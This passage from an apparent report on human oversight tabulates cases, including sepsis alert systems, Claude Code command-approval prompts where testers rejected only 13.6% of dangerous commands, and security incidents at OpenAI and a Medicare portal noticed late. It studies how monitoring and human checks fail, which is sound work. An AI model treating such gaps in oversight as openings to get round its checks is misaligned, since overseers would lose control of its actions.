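Article 14 would not have covered most of the cases in this section. The US hospitals are outside the EU, a general coding assistant would not usually count as high-risk, and the Act largely exempts testing before a product goes on the market. A sepsis model sold in Europe as a medical device would probably have to comply from August 2028.

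### The cases side by side

| Case | What the system or sender showed | Where, and to whom | When a person noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | An alert based on a risk score | In the patient record, to clinical staff | Unknown for version 2; staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of alerts in 2023 | Effect of version 2 on deaths unknown |
| Sepsis Watch | A list of patients at risk | On a dashboard, to a nurse who phones the doctor | When the nurse checks the dashboard and reaches the doctor | Benefit of the calls uncertain |
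| TREWS | An alert that asks for an evaluation | In the patient record, to a clinician | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts | Earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths after quick responses, but without randomisation |
| Claude Code prompts | A command to approve or reject | On the user's screen | At once, but testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands | Anthropic made an automated check the default |
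| Hugging Face attack | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | In OpenAI's security systems, to its responders | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended | OpenAI stopped the tests and changed its rules on when to pause |
| Medicare portal | No known alert in June; an email on 10 September | In a public inbox, to the agency's security staff | OpenAI by 12 August, the agency on 11 September | The agency took the portal offline on 15 September |
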